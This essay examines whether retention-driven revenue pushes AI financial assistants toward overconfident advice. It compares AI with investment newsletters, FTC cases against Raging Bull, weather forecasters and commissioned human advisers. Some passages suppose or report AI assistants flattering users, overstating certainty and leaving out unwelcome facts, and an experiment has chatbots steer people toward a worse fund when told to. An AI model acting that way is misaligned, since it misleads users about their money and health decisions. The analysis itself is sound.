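# Does the need to keep users push AI advisers toward hype?

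## What is the worry about AI advisers that must keep their users?

The worry is that a company whose income depends on keeping users will end up with an AI assistant that sounds more certain, or promises more, than the evidence supports. People ask assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for advice on money, health, law and work, often in place of a professional, a friend or a search engine. Many of the companies behind these assistants earn more when users come back. Businesses call the share of users who return or renew over a period *retention*, and the share who leave *churn*.

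The finance professor Pawan Jain illustrates this worry in an article for The Conversation, which also appeared at PBS News as *When managing your money* (2026) and at Live Science as *AI is giving people bad money advice*. In Jain's example, Suzy, who is 63 and recently retired, wants to know when to start drawing Social Security, the US public pension, and how to handle her retirement savings without a large tax bill. She types the details into a chatbot and gets a calm, well-organized answer that tells her to claim now and convert a certain amount of the savings, and explains why. Suzy follows it and never calls a financial planner. The advice may have been fine, but it may have left out that her spouse is younger and in poor health, which can reverse the Social Security calculation, or that the conversion would raise her premiums two years later for Medicare, the public health insurance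 for older Americans.

Some arithmetic shows why a confident answer is suspect here. Terzo (2026), in *Nearly Half of Americans Have Turned to AI for Financial Decisions*, describes a 62-year-old man with the same question of whether to claim now or wait. If he waits until 70, he gets $1,080 more a month for life but gives up $134,400 in earlier payments. The larger checks take about 124 months to make up that amount, so waiting pays off only if he lives past 80 or so. The right choice depends on how long he will live, which no adviser knows when he is 62. An answer that gives the break-even age and asks about his health reflects that uncertainty. A flat "wait, you'll come out ahead" is *hype*, meaning advice that states more certainty, or promises a larger benefit, than the evidence supports.

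Jain classes financial advice, like a mechanic's diagnosis, as what economists call a *credence good*, a service whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after receiving it. Users turn to a human when a chatbot fails in an obvious way, but carry on alone when its answer is fluent and wrong. Jain thinks undetected failures are the more common kind with money, because assistants do well on general topics, such as how compound interest works, and worst on rare, one-time decisions, such as exercising stock options or settling a divorce, where mistakes cost the most.

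Jain adds that when an AI tool's revenue depends on holding users' attention, there is an incentive for it to sound confident, because confidence keeps people on the platform. Sometimes the users who stay for that reason should have gone to a human instead. Jain credits this point to a new analysis, but the article gives no measurements to support it, so it remains a plausible hypothesis.

Some evidence supports the part of the story where Suzy never picks up the phone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment using questions chosen because the AI usually got them wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have dropped a correct answer for a wrong one. They also grew more confident. The researchers did not record whether anyone checked the advice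 elsewhere. Outside the laboratory, many people say they do check, including 83% of those who had used AI for a financial decision in a TD Bank survey that Terzo cites. *Got Money Questions?* (Jain, 2026), a follow-up article, also cites research in which AI use did not replace human advisers. Suzy's case is therefore possible but probably not typical.

### How many people ask AI about money

Published estimates run from 7% to 66%, and most of the organizations behind them sell related products or services. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup study done with Edward Jones, a brokerage built on human advisers. El Issa's *Data* reports a survey by NerdWallet, a comparison site that takes advertising money from financial firms. PLANADVISER's *While Clients May Be Using AI, They Still Want Human Support* gives figures from Addition Wealth, which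 sells financial guidance. *Consumers Ask AI Twice* comes from PYMNTS, a trade publisher that writes for banks and card issuers. Walster and Waters's *The Early Adopters* gives one figure from the Financial Health Network, a nonprofit, and another from Intuit Credit Karma, which earns money when its users take up loans and cards. For Britain, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg's *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026) cites a poll by the research company Opinium.

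| Survey | Whom the percentage describes | Share using AI for money questions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Health Network, 2025 | People in the US | 7% (3% in 2024) | Walster and Waters |
| Gallup and Edward Jones, 2026 | US adults who sought financial guidance in the past year | 18% | Kemp |
| Addition Wealth, 2026 | Survey respondents | 21% | PLANADVISER |
| PYMNTS, November 2026 | Consumers, past year | Nearly 25% | PYMNTS |
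| NerdWallet | Americans | 26% | El Issa |
| TD Bank, October 2026 | Americans, past year | 49% | Terzo |
| Opinium, 2026 | 836 UK retail investors | 54% | Greubel and colleagues |
| Intuit Credit Karma, 2025 | Americans who had already used generative AI | 66% | Walster and Waters |

Much of the spread comes from the second column. Gallup's 18% covers only people who looked for guidance. Three-quarters of US adults did, so the share of all adults is closer to 14%. *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (Rogers, 2026) reports this as nearly one in five US adults. In the same piece, the Edward Jones executive calls the public's low trust in AI good news for advisers. The sponsor has an obvious interest, but the method is good. According to The Commercial Record (2026), Gallup questioned 5,075 adults aged 21 and over from a probability-based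 panel, whose members it recruits at random instead of taking volunteers.

TD's 49% is harder to believe as a count of people who consult chatbots. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about half of adults used one for any purpose in February, up from a third in 2024. For TD's figure to count only chatbot users, nearly all of them would have to have asked about a financial decision. TD seems to count other tools too. In March, TD (2026) reported that 78% of Americans use "AI-enabled tools" in daily life, and a TD-sponsored page by Reuters Plus reported that use for personal finances rose from 10% to 55% in twelve months. However, MIT Sloan (2026) also reports that more than half of US and British adults have asked AI for financial advice. The surveys that cluster between 14% and 26% seem a safer guide to how many Americans do so in a given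 year. The share who use chatbots for medical advice is similar, at a quarter of adults or fewer in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026).

Estimates of harm call for the same caution. Jain cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Jain thinks the true share is higher, because people report only the losses they notice. But the Financial Health Network found that only 7% had used a chatbot for financial advice at all that year. The two figures conflict, so at least one survey had the wrong sample or asked the wrong question. The loss figure comes from Pearl.com, a professional services platform that could benefit from doubts about free chatbots.

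Suzy is a baby boomer, and Gallup found that only 7% of boomers turn to AI for guidance, though Credit Karma's figure, quoted by AARP, is 30%. People short of money may be more of a worry. Among Americans who sought guidance and whom Gallup classed as financially stressed, 21% used AI and 14% used a professional adviser. Among the financially fulfilled, 15% used AI and 60% used a professional. For many stressed users, a planner was never a realistic alternative to the chatbot. MIT Sloan's researchers found that AI generally gives sensible advice over the course of a life, and an article in the Tribune Chronicle (2026) calls it a useful free guide for 90% of a person's money questions, with the danger in the other 10%. Jain's argument concerns that 10% and who notices when a question falls into it.

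### Overconfidence and flattery are different faults

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the rate of being right. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers about tax and attaches "90% sure" to each. If 90 are right, it is well calibrated. If only 70 are right, its stated confidence is 20 points too high, which is called *overconfidence*. Attaching "70% sure" to those same answers would have made it perfectly calibrated, with no more knowledge of tax. The only difference is the wording, which a commercial incentive could plausibly distort.

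Overconfidence can be detected only over many answers, because even a well-calibrated adviser who is 90% sure is wrong one time in ten. A single answer can still be hype if it claims more than the evidence available at the time could support. Most advice also comes without percentages, which makes it hard to score. "Claim now," for example, implies high confidence without stating it.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It often occurs with overconfidence, but either can occur alone. Suppose Suzy writes that she plans to wait until 70 to claim, and the assistant replies that this is plainly a mistake and she should claim at once. The reply is far too confident, but it contradicts her, so it isn't flattery. Now suppose she writes that she plans to claim at once. The assistant replies that nobody can be certain about these things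 but her instinct sounds wise, and it leaves out her spouse's health because the subject might put her off. This reply flatters her despite its modest tone. Training the model to hedge more would fix the overconfidence in the first reply but not the flattery in the second.

### What each way of paying for advice rewards

Suppose Suzy takes her question to four human advisers who charge in different ways.

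A planner who charges by the hour earns more from a longer job, and so is tempted to find complications. But the planner loses no money by saying "this depends on your spouse's health, so let's look at that first." An adviser on commission earns money when Suzy buys a product, perhaps an annuity, from the firm that pays the commission. Greubel and colleagues write that such intermediaries may steer clients toward products that pay the intermediary more, even when a cheaper one holds the same underlying investments. This is a *conflict of interest*, in which the adviser gains from advice that is worse for the client.

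The subscription adviser earns money when Suzy renews. She decides whether to renew every month or year, long before anyone can know whether she claimed her pension at the right age, so the payment depends on how useful the advice feels at the time. Advertising pays for attention or clicks, so it rewards *engagement*, meaning how much and how often people use a product. It can also affect which options a reader sees first. According to NerdWallet's disclosure, payments from partners may influence which products it highlights and where they appear, but not its editors' opinions or ratings. The order of a list on such a site can therefore favor companies that pay, even if every sentence is true.

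Jain's worry concerns subscription and advertising, because under both of them sending Suzy to someone else can mean losing her. It doesn't follow that retention always rewards hype. People drop a weather app that keeps promising sun before rain, so where customers can check the product, a company keeps them by being right. With a credence good the check comes late or never, and the impression the advice makes has to stand in for it. (Human advisers may also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for the client's benefit. In IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*, the finance scholar Andrew Lo points out that AI has no such obligation.)

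### Three links, each of which can fail

Jain's claim is really a chain of three:

1. Certainty keeps users.
2. The company earns more from the users it keeps.
3. That gain changes the model's words.

Sounding certain might not help an AI adviser keep its users. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten dimensions. They found the expert advice more readable by about half a standard deviation, and thought the AI advice was more likely to mislead someone who knew little about finance. People may also rate an adviser highly without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues had people decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy,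 convincing and sycophantic than the human ones, yet their donations did not differ. Neither experiment measured whether people came back, so neither tests the claim directly. Gallup found that only 3% of US adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise, so many users must come for reasons other than trust. If they return because the assistant is free and instant, a company could make it sound much less certain and lose very few of them.

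The company might not profit from the users it keeps, or its profit might not rise in proportion to how much they use the assistant. A subscriber on a flat fee pays the same for ten questions a month as for a thousand, while the company pays for the computing power behind every answer. The company still wants the subscriber to renew, but it has little reason to want the extra 990 questions. Similarly, an employer that buys an assistant for its staff on a fixed contract pays the same whether or not any one employee returns.

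A company that profits from keeping users might still train its model for accuracy and never look at renewal figures. Bank of America's assistant Erica draws on predefined responses, so a commercial motive could affect its wording only through the people who write them. A model can also be overconfident for reasons unrelated to money, so overconfidence in an assistant does not show that a commercial motive caused it.

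A chatbot can steer customers toward its owner's interest if its instructions tell it to. Greubel and colleagues had participants choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index and differed only in fees. The fees scaled the same returns up or down, so one fund beat the other in every possible market, though participants could not easily see which. A chatbot told to promote the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice, while the same chatbot told to promote the worse fund lowered that share by 29.3 points. Presenting the chatbot as the tool of a bank with a stake in the choice made no detectable difference. Human advisers on commission changed people's choices less in both directions.

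Instructions can also push the other way. MIT IDE describes a chatbot that researchers built to correct people's mistaken beliefs about money. So an assistant's makers have a good deal of control over how it advises. But in both projects somebody told the model what to promote or correct. The need to keep users would have to act more indirectly, through a company's choices about which answers to reward in training and which version of the assistant to release, without anyone needing to ask for a more certain tone.

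## Do newsletters that live on subscriptions exaggerate?

Investment newsletters have sold advice by subscription for decades, so they are a natural place to look for the fault that Jain fears in AI assistants. A typical letter tells readers which stocks to buy, or how to divide their money between stocks and cash. The editor earns a fee when a reader subscribes and another when the reader renews, and normally gets no commission on the trades. (US law mostly treats such editors as publishers, not as personal advisers.)

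In 1979 Mark Hulbert went to a conference where investment advisers boasted of their results, in some cases more than 100% a year. He doubted them and began tracking their recommendations, which led to the Hulbert Financial Digest, a newsletter that graded other newsletters. According to CBS News, the newsletters trailed the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by 3.7 percentage points a year from 1981 to 2010. The index returned 12.1% a year, so $10,000 would have grown to about $308,000 over those 30 years, compared with about $112,000 at the newsletters' rate. The gap between the conference boasts and these returns suggests a good deal of hype, at least in what advisers said to win customers.

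### How good the advice was

*Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations* (Graham and Harvey, 1994) tested 237 newsletter strategies from June 1980 to December 1992. Each strategy told readers what share of their money to hold in stocks and what share in cash, so Graham and Harvey could reconstruct the portfolio of someone who followed the advice every month. They included newsletters that had shut down during the period. Only 13 of the 237 strategies lasted throughout, so an average of the survivors alone would have left out most of the failures.

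A newsletter that holds mostly cash will trail a rising market even if its editor makes no mistakes. Graham and Harvey therefore compared each newsletter strategy with a fixed mix of stocks and cash that was equally volatile. If a strategy's returns swung half as much as the market's, the mix was roughly half stocks and half cash every month. Of the 237 strategies, 200 did worse than their fixed mix. The editors were also poor at predicting market turns. Although 58.1% of the letters tended to raise their stock holdings before the market rose, 53.1% tended to raise them before it fell.

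In *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters*, Graham and Harvey (1997) studied 326 strategies from 1983 to 1995 and again found no skill in the group as a whole. But they thought a newsletter on a hot streak might be worth following.

Choosing individual stocks is a different skill from timing the market. Metrick (1998), in *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data*, examined stock picking using the complete stock recommendations of 153 newsletters over 17 years. Some newsletters had excellent records, but no more than luck would produce. (If none of the 153 editors had any skill, about eight should still land in the top 5% of the results expected from luck.) In the journal version, Metrick (1999) found no hot streaks in stock picking either.

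Jaffe and Mahoney (1998) studied the newsletters that Hulbert's digest followed and found much the same. According to LeCompte's *Classic Paper*, the recommended stocks returned 1.32% a month before trading costs from 1980 to 1996, against 1.26% for the S&P 500. That small lead disappeared when Jaffe and Mahoney compared the picks with stocks of similar size, price and book value, and the newsletters' heavy trading would have reduced readers' returns further.

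### Poor results do not prove exaggeration

A newsletter's performance doesn't show whether its editor exaggerates. An editor might honestly write "I'd hold 60% in stocks, but I can't promise this will beat an index fund" and then fail to beat one, while another might pick stocks well but promise twice the returns they deliver. To detect hype in the advice itself, a researcher would have to record what each editor claimed about each pick, such as a target price or a probability, and compare those claims with what happened. All three teams scored the picks but did not examine the wording.

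Most letters arguably exaggerated just by charging for stock picks. Charging implies, however modest the prose, that the picks are worth more than the fee, and for most letters that was false. This argument has some force, but readers may also pay for ideas or entertainment, and plenty of editors probably believed in their own methods.

One detail points the other way. An equal blend of all the portfolios that Graham and Harvey rebuilt was only about half as volatile as the stock market, so on average the letters kept something like half of their readers' money out of stocks. Editors who wanted only to excite people with the prospect of gains would presumably have told them to buy more, especially in the 1980s, when shares did very well. (A confident prediction of a crash can be hype too, so this isn't decisive.)

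### Subscribers punish some failure

Jaffe and Mahoney found that newsletters with poor records were more likely to go out of business. The obvious explanation is that disappointed readers left, though the study measured closures rather than renewals, and some editors may have given up for other reasons. If readers did leave, confident prose did not fully protect editors whose picks lost money, and the need to keep subscribers gave editors at least some reason to be right.

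But this discipline was weak. The Granville Market Letter, one of the best-known letters, had a portfolio for traders that lost 5.4% a year over the 13 years in Graham and Harvey's data. A reader who followed it throughout would have lost about half their money, yet the letter was still publishing at the end of that period. Subscribers also couldn't learn much from a single year's result about whether to stay. After adjustment for volatility, a strategy that had trailed the market one year had a 67.6% chance of trailing it the next, compared with 62.7% for a strategy that had beaten the market. Switching from last year's loser to last year's winner therefore reduced a reader's chance of trailing the market by only about five percentage points.

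Jaffe and Mahoney also found that newsletters tended to recommend stocks that had recently done well. An editor worried about losing readers might do this because a stock that everyone has watched go up is easy to promote and defend. But an editor who sincerely expects rising stocks to keep rising would choose the same ones, so we can't infer the motive from the picks alone.

Readers can also keep responding strongly to advice that does nothing for them. *Do Investment Newsletters Move Markets?* studied a letter that recommended stocks which company insiders had been buying. It had around 10,000 subscribers and made 220 recommendations between November 2001 and December 2010, according to a summary by the CFA Institute (2013), a professional body for investment analysts. Subscribers traded aggressively on the picks, yet the picks earned no more than the usual return for their risk. So the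 letter kept going for at least nine years on advice that added no value, roughly as one would expect of a credence good, though a determined subscriber could have worked out the picks' returns.

### Raging Bull and WealthPress

The best evidence of overt hype comes from law enforcement. Raging Bull, a New Hampshire company, sold stock and option tips through online subscriptions. In December 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, sued the company and the people who ran it. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) put the cost to customers at more than $137 million over three years. Its *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2022) raised the figure to more than $197 million.

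Raging Bull's promotions offered to teach people how to double or triple their accounts in a week. In one webinar Kyle Dennis, an instructor, compared a trading system to a casino bet on black, except that the odds of doubling your money were "more like 95/5". Those odds are implausible, because a customer who began with $1,000 and staked everything on ten such trades in a row would have about a 60% chance of finishing with more than $1 million. According to the FTC, Dennis admitted under oath that he did not track his subscribers' results, so he had no basis for telling them what they were likely to earn.

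The FTC also alleged that the company's founders, Jeff Bishop and Jason Bond, posed as trading millionaires while living mainly on subscription fees, and that both had persistently lost money on their own trades. Dennis received more than a third of the net revenue from sales and automatic renewals of the services he fronted. On this account, the "experts" earned money when customers signed up and stayed, whether or not anyone's trades were profitable.

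The company allegedly kept customers not only through hype but also by making it hard to cancel. Those who tried faced long phone waits, dropped calls and rules that differed between services, and the FTC said that some paid for renewals they did not want. A high renewal rate at such a firm would therefore be weak evidence of how persuasive its experts were.

The company and its founders settled in March 2022 for $2.425 million. They also agreed to make no earnings claims without written evidence that the results were typical, to get customers' express consent to recurring charges, and to make cancelling easy, with no more than ten minutes on hold. More than 9,800 customers shared the money, and the median refund was $133, according to Fox Business (*Raging Bull customers see $2.4M in refunds*).

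Raging Bull denied the charges and admitted no liability, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. In a statement quoted in NHPR's *N.H. stock tip firm settles with FTC, declares 'total vindication'*, the company said it had rebutted every core allegation. The payment was small, a little over 1% of the alleged losses. That might mean the case was weak, but a Supreme Court ruling had also cut back the FTC's power to recover money, so the agency could claim none of the $13.6 million it said Dennis had pocketed. NHPR adds that the company settled separately with New Hampshire regulators in 2021, returning more than $700,000 to investors and paying $675,000 in fines.

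WealthPress, another seller of trading advice, agreed to refund more than $1.2 million and pay a $500,000 penalty. One of its videos advertised potentially making $24,840 or more every week with no knowledge of the market. The FTC alleged that many of the winning trades in such videos never happened. So many customers demanded their money back that Mastercard put the firm on a list of problem merchants.

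Nearly all of this hype was in the sales pitch. A trade alert that tells subscribers to buy a certain option at a certain price may contain no exaggeration, but the video that sold the alerts made a false promise. The fine print, by contrast, told readers to assume that the company's information was "not trustworthy unless verified", as quoted by Clough (2020) in *FTC Says Stock Tip Site Raging Bull Really A Fraudulent Bear*. With an AI assistant, the pitch and the product are less separate, since each answer is both the advice and the user's reason to come back.

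Raging Bull also aimed its pitch mostly at people who had not yet bought the service it was selling. A firm whose customers lose money and leave must keep finding new ones, so high churn could encourage hype at least as much as the wish to keep customers does. Raging Bull's hype looks to me more like a result of churn than of trying to keep subscribers.

### What audiences reward elsewhere

Social media shows in more detail which advisers attract an audience. In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) analyzed 72 million posts by more than 29,000 financial influencers on StockTwits, a free site where people post about stocks. They use "finfluencers" to mean people who post investment ideas there, whether or not they make a living from it. For each finfluencer, they estimated what a follower would have earned beyond the usual return for the risk. Because luck affects these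 returns, they modeled each result as true skill plus random noise, then worked out which mix of positive, zero and negative skill best fitted the data.

By that estimate, 28% of the finfluencers had skill, 17% had none, and 55% gave advice that lost 2.3% a month relative to ordinary returns. The skilled ones had fewer followers and posted less. The others were persistently too optimistic and posted most around price peaks.

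This roughly fits Jain's argument, which predicts that exaggeration and a large audience go together. But Kakhbod and colleagues counted followers, not income or renewals, so this isn't a test of subscriptions. Optimism may not have attracted the followers, either. Frequent posting could have, or people may have sought out finfluencers who already shared their hopes. Who gets to publish also seems to matter. Kakhbod and colleagues cite earlier research on Seeking Alpha, a site that curates its contributors, in which 56% of authors predicted stock returns correctly.

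Weather forecasts are easier to score, because they come with probabilities and the outcome is known within days. A broadcaster might have a motive to overstate the chance of rain, because viewers soaked on a supposedly dry day are probably angrier than viewers who carried an umbrella for nothing. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked the channel's forecasts for 42 US locations over 14 months from November 2004. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

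Bickel and Kim suggest that the channel's software, rather than a wish to please viewers, could have produced the errors at the low end. Forecasters changed the description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software adjusted the percentage to fit. It seemed to treat all chances below 30% as more or less equally dry. Even if the channel was pleasing its audience, it did so by hedging, which is a poor match for hype. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain when the true figure is 5.5% sounds less sure of a dry day than the evidence allows.

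In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) compared The Weather Channel with the taxpayer-funded National Weather Service. They used almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010, including some from a third provider. One of their measures was the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the day stays dry and 0.64 if it rains. For next-day forecasts in the cooler half of the year, the Weather Service scored 0.090 and The Weather Channel 0.098.

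In the cooler months, the channel put the chance of rain 3.2 percentage points too high on average, compared with 0.6 points in the warmer months. The Weather Service put it too low, by 1.7 points in the cooler months and 3.0 in the warmer ones. Some of that error may come from the method, because Bickel and colleagues counted a missing percentage as zero and the Weather Service often left out chances of 10%. Still, the Weather Service's forecasts showed some bias even though it had no subscribers or advertisers to keep.

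### When subscribers pay for caution

Credit ratings provide the best counterexample. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The large US agencies once sold their ratings to investors, and later began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's did in 1974. In between, both agencies graded the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid Standard & Poor's.

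*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's ratings with those of Standard & Poor's. When issuers paid Moody's and the investors who read the ratings paid Standard & Poor's, Standard & Poor's was more cautious, giving lower ratings on average. After it also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

The lower grades show caution, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. Bond investors are also unusual readers, since many are professionals with large sums at stake and good reason to drop an agency whose top-rated borrowers default. Still, the comparison is evidence against a general rule that subscription income leads to hype. Much seems to depend on whether the people paying want to hear about risks and can tell when an adviser has hidden them.

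### Why the newsletter record is thin

*Do Investment Newsletters Move Markets?* notes in its review of earlier work that most research on newsletters draws on one archive, Hulbert's. The main studies therefore overlap and are not fully independent. They also stop in the 1990s, well before online alert services like Raging Bull. None follows individual subscribers to see whether bolder claims made them renew.

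In *Investment Newsletters Lose Their Referee*, Hulbert told Goldberg that Dow Jones, which owned the Hulbert digest, did not see it as a profitable business. Hulbert looked for a buyer, but Goldberg thought the database would probably lapse and nobody would then be able to tell which newsletters were lying about their results.

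## How do commissions change financial advice?

Unlike a newsletter editor, an adviser on commission earns more from some of a client's purchases than from others. Researchers have also studied these advisers more closely than newsletters, because they can use *mystery-shopper audits*, in which trained people pose as clients with assigned profiles and record the advice they get.

### Mystery shoppers in Boston

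Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar sent mystery shoppers to financial advisers in the Boston area between April and August 2008 (*The Market for Financial Advice*, 2010). The shoppers asked how to invest about $50,000 or $100,000 of retirement savings. Most of the advisers worked for banks or retail investment firms and earned commissions.

The audit depended on the difference between index funds, which copy a market index cheaply, and actively managed funds, which charge more for a manager who picks the investments. On average the managers don't earn back their fees, so standard advice for an ordinary saver is to buy index funds. The researchers randomly gave each shopper one of four portfolios, two of which contained a common mistake.

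| What the shopper held | What the shopper told the adviser | Visits by August 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in one industry that had done well the year before | Wanted to find more industries like it | 103 |
| 30% in the shares of their own employer | Thought well of the employer | 62 |
| Low-fee index funds and bonds | Asked about investing in index funds | 49 |
| Only bank certificates of deposit | Wanted a better return and had no view on how to get it | 70 |

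The portfolios differed in how the adviser's income related to the client's interest. Chasing last year's winners takes repeated trades, which generate fees, so an adviser gains by going along with it. Someone with 30% of their savings in their employer's shares should sell most of them, and the adviser would earn fees on whatever replaced them, so honest advice also benefits the adviser. The index portfolio needs almost no changes, so an adviser earns little from it unless they can talk the client out of it.

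The financial crisis cut the study short at 284 visits. Schoar (2025), in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, gives totals for a later sample of 456 visits in the Boston and New York areas. Advisers recommended actively managed funds in 50% of those visits and index funds in 10%. (In the smaller sample the figures were 50% and 7.5%.)

Advisers were most critical of the best portfolio, which held index funds. They were 28 percentage points less likely to tell shoppers with this portfolio to put more into their current strategy than to tell return-chasers to do so, and 40 points more likely to tell them not to. These comparisons rest on 204 visits. Moving the index portfolio into typical active funds would have added about one percentage point a year in fees, which over 30 years would cut its expected final value by about 24%.

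Mullainathan and colleagues conclude that advisers encouraged return-chasing, but this is true mainly by comparison. Advisers urged the client to do more of the same in only 27 of the 206 visits where shoppers recorded an answer. Even if all 27 clients were return-chasers, they would make up about a quarter of the return-chasers.

Most advisers mentioned fees without being asked, but many did so to play them down, for instance by saying that a 2% fee was not much above the industry average. This was about the closest behavior to hype that the audit recorded. The shoppers noted which products advisers recommended, but not how sure the advisers sounded.

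The researchers varied the clients, not the advisers' pay, so the audit can't show that commissions caused the bad advice. The same advisers might have recommended the same funds on a salary. Schoar reports stronger effects among brokers than among advisers with a fiduciary duty. Pay could explain that difference, but the two jobs may also attract different people.

### Most shoppers would have gone back

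After each visit, the shoppers said whether they would return to that adviser with their own money. They said yes after 70% of visits in both the smaller and the larger sample.

These shoppers knew more than most clients do. They were college-educated, had trained in the basics of finance, and had passed a test that about one candidate in ten failed. Advisers recommended active funds in half of the visits, and shoppers would have refused to return after only 30% of visits. Even if every refusal followed a recommendation of active funds, that leaves at least a fifth of all visits in which the adviser recommended them and the shopper would still have gone back, though saying so committed the shopper to nothing.

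Some advisers were also hard to judge in advance because in 84 of the 284 visits they refused to give specific advice until the client had moved money to their firm.

Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, describes a laboratory experiment on whether clients recognize good advice. Each participant watched a randomly chosen video in which an adviser argued for either active funds or index funds. Participants who knew a lot about finance rated the case for index funds higher and marked down advisers who argued against it. Those who knew little rated all the advice about the same, and either video could change their minds. Repeat business from the second group would therefore be almost no evidence that an adviser was good. Schoar infers that honest advisers may struggle to compete when rivals can lure poorly informed customers with exaggerated claims.

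The shoppers with employer shares were discouraged about as often as the return-chasers, and were 20 points less likely to be recommended active funds. An adviser who cared only about fees would have told them to sell their shares. Mullainathan and colleagues suspect that advisers sometimes catered to a client's beliefs to establish credibility, since criticizing a client's employer is unlikely to win the client's trust. They also point out that an adviser who contradicts a client too strongly might lose the client.

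If that's right, some advisers passed up a commission to stay on good terms. I put only modest weight on it, because it rests on 62 visits and a guess about motives. The researchers offer another explanation, that advisers assumed people with a lot of employer stock were cautious and wouldn't want an active fund.

### Life insurance agents in India

Whether an active fund is a bad recommendation depends a little on the client and the fund. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) studies life insurance in India, where bad advice is much easier to identify. Agents there sell *term* policies, which pay only if the customer dies within a set period, and *whole life* or *endowment* policies, which combine insurance with savings.

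The savings policies were a bad deal for customers. One cost 15,140 rupees a year (about $300) for ten years, paid around 200,000 rupees if the customer died during that time, and returned 137,782 rupees at the end. A term policy from the same company cost 3,409 rupees a year and paid over two million rupees on death. A customer who bought the term policy and put the remaining 11,731 rupees a year into government savings certificates at 8% would have had about ten times the coverage and finished with 169,942 rupees.

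The ranking was reversed for the agent. At one Indian bank that sold MetLife policies, first-year commissions were capped at 35% of the premium for savings policies and 25% for term policies. At those rates, an agent would earn up to about 5,300 rupees on the savings policy above and 850 on the term policy.

The researchers sent shoppers to agents 229 times in Ahmedabad and 594 times in Chennai, according to IFMR LEAD, an Indian research institute. In the first two dozen pilot visits, every agent proposed a savings policy. The researchers then had shoppers add that they wanted insurance against risk and preferred to save in a bank, and 9% of agents recommended term insurance. In the main experiment, when term insurance was the suitable product, 5% of agents recommended it alone and 74% recommended only whole life. One agent asked a shopper, "You want term: Are you planning on killing yourself?"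 Another said that term insurance was not for women.

The main experiment separated what customers needed from what they believed. Some shoppers said they needed cheap protection, while others said they lacked the discipline to save, which might justify a savings policy. Independently of their stated need, each shopper mentioned having heard that either term insurance or the savings policy might be good for them. A stated need for cheap protection made agents 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in the recommendation. An uninformed belief that term insurance was good had nearly as large an effect, raising the likelihood by 10 points.

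Agents went along with the customer's belief even when correcting it would have earned them more, as when someone who had trouble saving asked about term insurance. Anagol and colleagues think agents feared losing the sale if they contradicted customers. But agents mostly pleased the customer and kept the commission by adding a cheap term policy to the expensive one.

The threat of losing a customer sometimes improved the advice. Some shoppers needed term insurance but said they had heard that whole life was better. Agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation if the shopper had heard this from a competing agent they might buy from, rather than from a friend. In a separate experiment, showing some knowledge of insurance had about the same effect. In both cases, agents usually recommended a savings policy as well.

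### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

Advisers who recommend expensive funds may honestly believe in them rather than be knowingly cheating their clients. A mystery shopper couldn't tell the difference.

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) examines how advisers invested their own money. It uses trading records from two Canadian firms, covering almost 500,000 clients and more than 4,000 advisers from 1999 to 2013. About three-quarters of the advisers kept a personal portfolio at their firm. The advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold and had no fiduciary duty under Canadian law. If they were recommending funds they knew were bad, they would probably have bought better ones for themselves.

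Advisers' own portfolios resembled their clients'. Their own funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, against 2.36% for their clients' funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues report in their 2016 draft that the funds clients bought had, on average, beaten 60% of funds the year before. For advisers the figure was 63%, so they chased returns slightly more than their clients did. Both groups trailed comparable passive investments by about 3% a year after fees, even counting the commissions advisers earned on their own purchases. An investor who trails by that much for 20 years ends up with over 40% less money.

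The same test can reveal a conflict of interest. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite Levitt and Syverson's finding that real estate agents leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more.

Advisers kept chasing returns and buying expensive active funds after they left the industry, when they had no clients left to persuade. This suggests that they hadn't bought bad funds just so they could tell clients they owned them too. Their habits showed no systematic change from before they entered the industry to after they left, which also makes it less likely that years of earning commissions had taught them to believe in the products. The firms were not obviously responsible either. In the 2016 draft, client characteristics explained 1.0% of the variation in how much clients chased returns. Adding which firm they used raised this to 1.1%, and adding which adviser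 they had raised it to 16.5%.

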